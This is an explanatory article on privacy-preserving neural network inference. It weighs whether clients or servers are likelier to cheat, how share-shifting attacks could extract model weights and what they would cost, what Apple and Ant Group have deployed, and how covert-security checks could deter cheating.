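| Mosformer | One of three servers | No two servers collude | BERT-base, 128 tokens | 59 s, 4.6 GB online; 548 s, 67 GB before |
| Mosformer's comparison protocol | One of three servers | No two servers collude | ResNet50, ImageNet | 11 s, 4.4 GB online |
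| CrypTFlow with hardware | One of three parties | No two parties collude; nobody can forge the chips' signatures | ResNet50, ImageNet | Under 2 min |

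## How likely deviation is in practice

Protocols that hold both parties to the rules are slow or need outside help, so it matters which party is likely to cheat. In their talk on Muse, Lehmkuhl and colleagues argue that it is the client, because a service has only one server but many clients, who have different setups and incentives and can easily stay anonymous.

If one client in 10,000 would try to steal the model, a service with 50,000 clients has a 99% chance of having at least one such client. One is enough, because every client queries the same weights. So even if clients are just as honest as companies, a dishonest client is more likely than a dishonest server when there are many more clients than companies. But a dishonest server could do more harm than any one client, since it could read the inputs of all 50,000.

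### Whether reputation keeps a server honest

Dong and colleagues, who designed Fusion to catch false answers, make the opposite assumption. They trust the client to follow the protocol but see no reason to believe that the server always will. Both positions are arguments about incentives, and both parties' incentives vary between services.

Reputation can deter only cheating that somebody might notice. A server that returns random diagnoses will eventually lose its customers. But a Delphi server can read the client's input, which the client most needs to protect, and still return the right answer. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) likewise warn in *Conan* that a server can steal inputs while appearing to provide a correct service.

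Chen and colleagues also expect a dishonest server to save computing power by running a worse model. That motive applies mainly to fully homomorphic services, since the client of a hybrid protocol would notice a smaller network. Bad weights in a network of the right size take as much computation as good ones, so using them would save the server only the effort of training a better model.

An honest company can also lose control of its server. A semi-honest protocol still helps if an intruder only copies files and logs, because these contain masked or encrypted values. But an intruder who can change the server's software can make it deviate from the protocol, as can a rogue employee or a government that orders the company to change the software. None of them is deterred by the risk to the company's reputation. Brüggemann and colleagues trust the provider partly because it can afford rigorous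 security measures, which protect against intruders better than the company's concern for its reputation does.

A protocol's design also depends on which party it trusts. In Muse, the server keeps the key for the authentication tags and garbles the circuits. In Conan, the client does both. Before any predictions, Conan's server commits to its weights and proves in zero knowledge that they reach the promised accuracy on test data the client chose. Conan needs up to 163 times less communication than general maliciously secure protocols, but a dishonest client would hold the key meant to expose cheating.

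### Clients with a name and a contract

Some clients are identifiable and accountable. Brüggemann and colleagues describe an online store that buys a credit score from a provider with a secret model to find out whether a new customer who ordered on invoice is likely to pay. The provider knows the store, but the researchers still treat the store as possibly malicious because a single client that learns the model could threaten the provider's business.

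A contract makes cheating riskier only if the provider can detect and prove it. With a protocol like Delphi, the provider can do neither, because shifted shares look the same as honest ones. The store's computers might also be under someone else's control, and a competitor could sign up through a front company.

The provider can still count queries. If a credit model returns one score, a store can extract about one weight per shifted query, so stealing a model with 50,000 weights would take about 50,000 queries. Shifted queries are useless for checking customers, so a store that normally checks 200 customers a day would have to double its queries for about 250 days. The provider might attribute the increase to business growth, but it would have a reason to ask about it.

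### What companies have deployed

Apple uses homomorphic encryption in several features that run on over a billion devices, according to *Apple's Deployment of Homomorphic Encryption at Scale* (Rishi and Mughees, 2025). These features recognise landmarks in photos, identify callers, show a company's logo beside its emails, and check web addresses for parental controls.

In the photo feature, a model on the phone finds a possible landmark and turns that part of the picture into a list of numbers. The phone encrypts the list, and Apple's server compares it with the landmarks in one part of a database without decrypting it. The server returns encrypted similarity scores and landmark names, and another model on the phone picks the best match. The phone has to specify which part of the database to search, which could reveal something about the photo, so it also sends fake queries and routes all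 queries through another company's relay, which hides the phone's IP address.

Share shifting has no secret layers to target here, because the neural networks run on the phone and the server only compares an encrypted query with a database. Apple doesn't promise to keep the database secret either. In the documentation of *Swift Homomorphic Encryption*, the library it has released for such lookups, Apple warns that a client may learn entries it did not request.

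A dishonest server is the greater concern. Asi, Boemer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Wally* that the photo search protocol is private against semi-honest attackers, provided that the relay and the server don't collude. They argue that a relay has a strong economic reason not to collude, because many other applications depend on its trustworthiness. *Muse* gives a similar reason for trusting the server.

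The library's documentation also tells developers not to send the server any information about a decrypted result, because that could let the server recover the client's secret key. To guard against a malicious server, the client should check that the decrypted data have the expected format. The version of Wally in the paper needs extra care because, after decrypting the scores, the phone makes a second query for the landmark's details, and the part of the database it names depends on those scores. Fake queries and the relay obscure this. In Apple's description of the live feature, the details arrive with the scores, so the phone doesn't need the second query.

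Apple now lets other companies connect their own servers to this system, as described in *Verify identity and establish trust*. Truecaller, a caller-identification app, uses it on the iPhone. This weakens the assumption that a single accountable provider runs the server, since it may now belong to any of many app developers.

Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, is closer to private inference with secret weights. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022) developed the hybrid protocol *Cheetah* at Ant, Alibaba and Zhejiang University. Most of the researchers behind *PUMA*, which runs LLaMA-7B, also work at Ant. *SecretFlow-SPU* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) presents the company's general framework for private machine learning. Cheetah and PUMA both assume semi-honest parties.

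It is less clear whether paying customers run such protocols. Ant Group offers a platform called SecretFlow Cloud for hosting language models and running them on encrypted data. The company attributes the protection to "integrated software-hardware cryptographic computing technologies", which suggests that it relies at least partly on special hardware. In an article reposted by BestHub, Ant also describes using both trusted hardware and multi-party computation.

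### Hardware instead of cryptography

The hardware approach, known as confidential computing, runs the model inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a processor. According to *Accelerating 2PC-based ML with Limited Trusted Hardware* (2020), an outsider who inspects this environment should learn only the program's input-output behaviour. The client checks a signed statement from the chip about which program is running, then sends its encrypted input. The chip decrypts the input and runs the model on the plaintext.

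This approach removes most of the overhead. According to the same paper, one ResNet-32 prediction requires over 6 gigabytes of traffic with the best cryptographic systems that use two cloud providers. The approach also avoids share shifting, because the client receives only the answer, and makes it harder for a server to cheat, because the signed statement would reveal a changed program. But both parties have to trust the chip's maker and hope that nobody can read the secrets indirectly, for instance from the chip's timing or memory accesses.

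Apple relies on hardware for AI requests that are too large for the phone. *Apple's AI pitch will live or die by its privacy promise* (Preston, 2026) reports that Apple considers this cloud processing as private as on-device processing, even though it is expanding to Google's servers. IBM's *Security aspects* notes that current applications of fully homomorphic encryption consider only semi-honest attackers, and suggests adding trusted hardware to protect the integrity of results.

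| System | Secret weights on the server | Client's role between layers | What the security depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's photo search | No, a database | None | Semi-honest parties, independent relay |
| Apple's caller and web address lookups | No, a database | None | Client reveals nothing about decrypted results, independent relay |
| Cheetah | Yes | Holds and returns shares | Semi-honest parties |
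| PUMA | Yes | None, unless it is a computing party | Semi-honest parties, no collusion |
| Confidential computing | Usually | None | The chip and the program it certifies |

Of these systems, only Cheetah lets every client shift shares. If few services run protocols of this kind, the attack has few possible targets. Lehmkuhl and colleagues, like Chen and Fan, tested their attacks on their own networks, not on someone else's service. Public reports would be a poor guide to how often clients cheat, because a server that doesn't check shares can't detect it. The effort an attack takes is easier to estimate.

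### The bill for stealing one model

ResNet-18 has 11.7 million parameters. Extracting them from class labels would take about 536 million queries at Chen and Fan's average of 45.8 queries per parameter. If the server returns 1,000 scores, one query per 1,000 parameters implies only 11,700 queries. That figure is an extrapolation, since nobody has reported running the score-based attack on a network this size. It is also somewhat low, because the last layer has 512 inputs, so a query can reveal at most 512 weights from any earlier layer. This limit raises the total to about 22,400.

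Huang and colleagues report that Cheetah runs ResNet-50 over an internet connection in less than 2.5 minutes, with 2.3 gigabytes of traffic. ResNet-18 is smaller and should be faster, so the time in the table is probably too high.

| Attack | Queries | Time, one query at a time | Time with 1,000 sessions at once | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores, 1,000 weights per query | 11,700 | 20 days | 29 minutes | 27 TB |
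| Scores, at most 512 weights from earlier layers | 22,400 | 39 days | 56 minutes | 52 TB |
| Labels only | 536 million | 2,550 years | 2.5 years | 1.2 million TB |

At an assumed price of five cents per gigabyte, the traffic alone would cost between $1,300 and $2,600 for the score-based attack and about $62 million for the label-based one. Nobody would pay $62 million for a ResNet-18, which anyone can train on public photographs for far less. The score-based attack could be worthwhile if the model were trained on data that is hard to get, such as a hospital's scans.

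An attacker who sees only labels can also use them to train a substitute model, which takes fewer queries than share shifting. Chen and Fan's comparison of attacks includes methods that do this with less than one ordinary query per parameter, in one case far less. Share shifting makes sense only for an attacker who needs the weights themselves, perhaps to look for traces of the training data or to design pictures that fool the original model.

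The estimate is more speculative for language models, because nobody has demonstrated share shifting on one. LLaMA-7B's hidden layers pass on 4,096 numbers per token. If each query revealed 4,096 of the model's 7 billion weights, the attack would need 1.7 million queries. At BumbleBee's speed of 14 minutes per token, it would take about 45 years, or 17 days with 1,000 parallel sessions.

Private inference is so slow that it limits how many queries a client can make. At 2.5 minutes per query, a client that runs one session at a time can make at most 576 queries a day. Faster protocols will remove this protection. Rishi and Mughees report over 25,000 queries per second for Apple's search method, in a test that assumes 10,000 processor cores. Those are simple database lookups, but a model service that ran at the same rate could answer all 536 million queries in six hours.

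With a limit of 100 queries per account per day, the score-based attack that needs the fewest queries would take one account about four months, or 117 accounts one day. The label-only attack would take about 14,700 accounts a year. Accounts working together can divide the label-only attack by layer. In the score-based attack, they have to finish later layers before earlier ones, but they can share the work within each layer.

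Limits are harder to enforce when the service hides who its clients are. Apple's system uses Private Access Tokens, which prove that a request comes from a genuine Apple device without revealing whose it is. The token issuer could limit how many tokens each device gets. An attacker would then need many devices, which cost more than email addresses.

### Distillation as evidence of motive

American AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have accused DeepSeek and other Chinese developers of distillation, which means copying a model's behaviour by training on its answers. The practice is common and not in itself illegal, though both companies restrict it in their terms of use.

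If the accusations are right, some companies want copies of their rivals' models badly enough to break the terms of use. That supports Muse's assumption that clients may be malicious and suggests that a contract alone won't stop everyone.

Distillation is weaker evidence that anyone would shift shares, because it needs only ordinary queries and works on services that don't use private inference. A company that can copy a model's abilities this way has less reason to attack a cryptographic protocol for the exact weights. Muse and SIMC wouldn't prevent distillation, and Chen and colleagues put model extraction outside the scope of Conan and all similar two-party protocols. Private inference may make distillation harder to stop, because a provider that can't read its clients' queries can't look for suspicious patterns in them.

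### Catching cheaters some of the time

Full malicious security makes successful cheating almost impossible. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (2007), Aumann and Lindell proposed an intermediate level of security for parties that would cheat if they could get away with it but fear exposure. A protocol has covert security with deterrence factor ε if the honest party catches any attempt to cheat with probability at least ε. In the strictest of their definitions, a cheater who is caught learns nothing, but one who escapes detection may learn everything.

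For a server that garbles circuits, this can mean making ten copies and letting the client open nine at random. If one copy is bad, the client finds it 90% of the time. Ten copies are far fewer than the 125 that bring the risk down to one in a trillion. (The parties also have to check the wire labels, or the server could cheat there instead.)

Random checks could also work against a share-shifting client. In Delphi, the client makes both of its shifts during preprocessing, before it has an input. The server could have the client prepare slightly more predictions than it needs, then pick some at random and demand the random numbers the client used to prepare them, including those for the oblivious transfers. The server could then check whether the client asked for the right labels. The parties would throw away the checked predictions, so the check would reveal nothing about a real input. This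 is only a sketch, and the client would also have to return the circuits' output labels so that it couldn't cheat later.

The attack is vulnerable to random checks because it needs so many dishonest queries. If the server opened 1% of the predictions, it would add about 1% to the preprocessing, and a client that shifted shares 11,700 times would have practically no chance of escaping detection. If the server opened only one prediction in a thousand, the client's chance would still be only about one in 120,000.

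A server that wants one particular person's scan needs to cheat only once, so the client needs a much higher deterrence factor. The client also needs a way to convince others that the server cheated, because otherwise the server can deny it. *Calling Out Cheaters* (Asharov and Orlandi, 2012) added this by giving the honest party a certificate of the cheating that anyone can check. Such a certificate would make a provider's reputation matter much more, because customers could learn about cheating that would otherwise stay hidden.

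Deterrence also depends on what a cheater loses if caught. The online store could lose its contract and face a lawsuit. An anonymous client loses only an account, and with 1% of predictions opened, it would use up about 118 accounts to complete the 11,700 queries. That is only a nuisance if accounts are free, but if each one requires a deposit or a separate phone, the checks could make the theft cost more than the model is worth.
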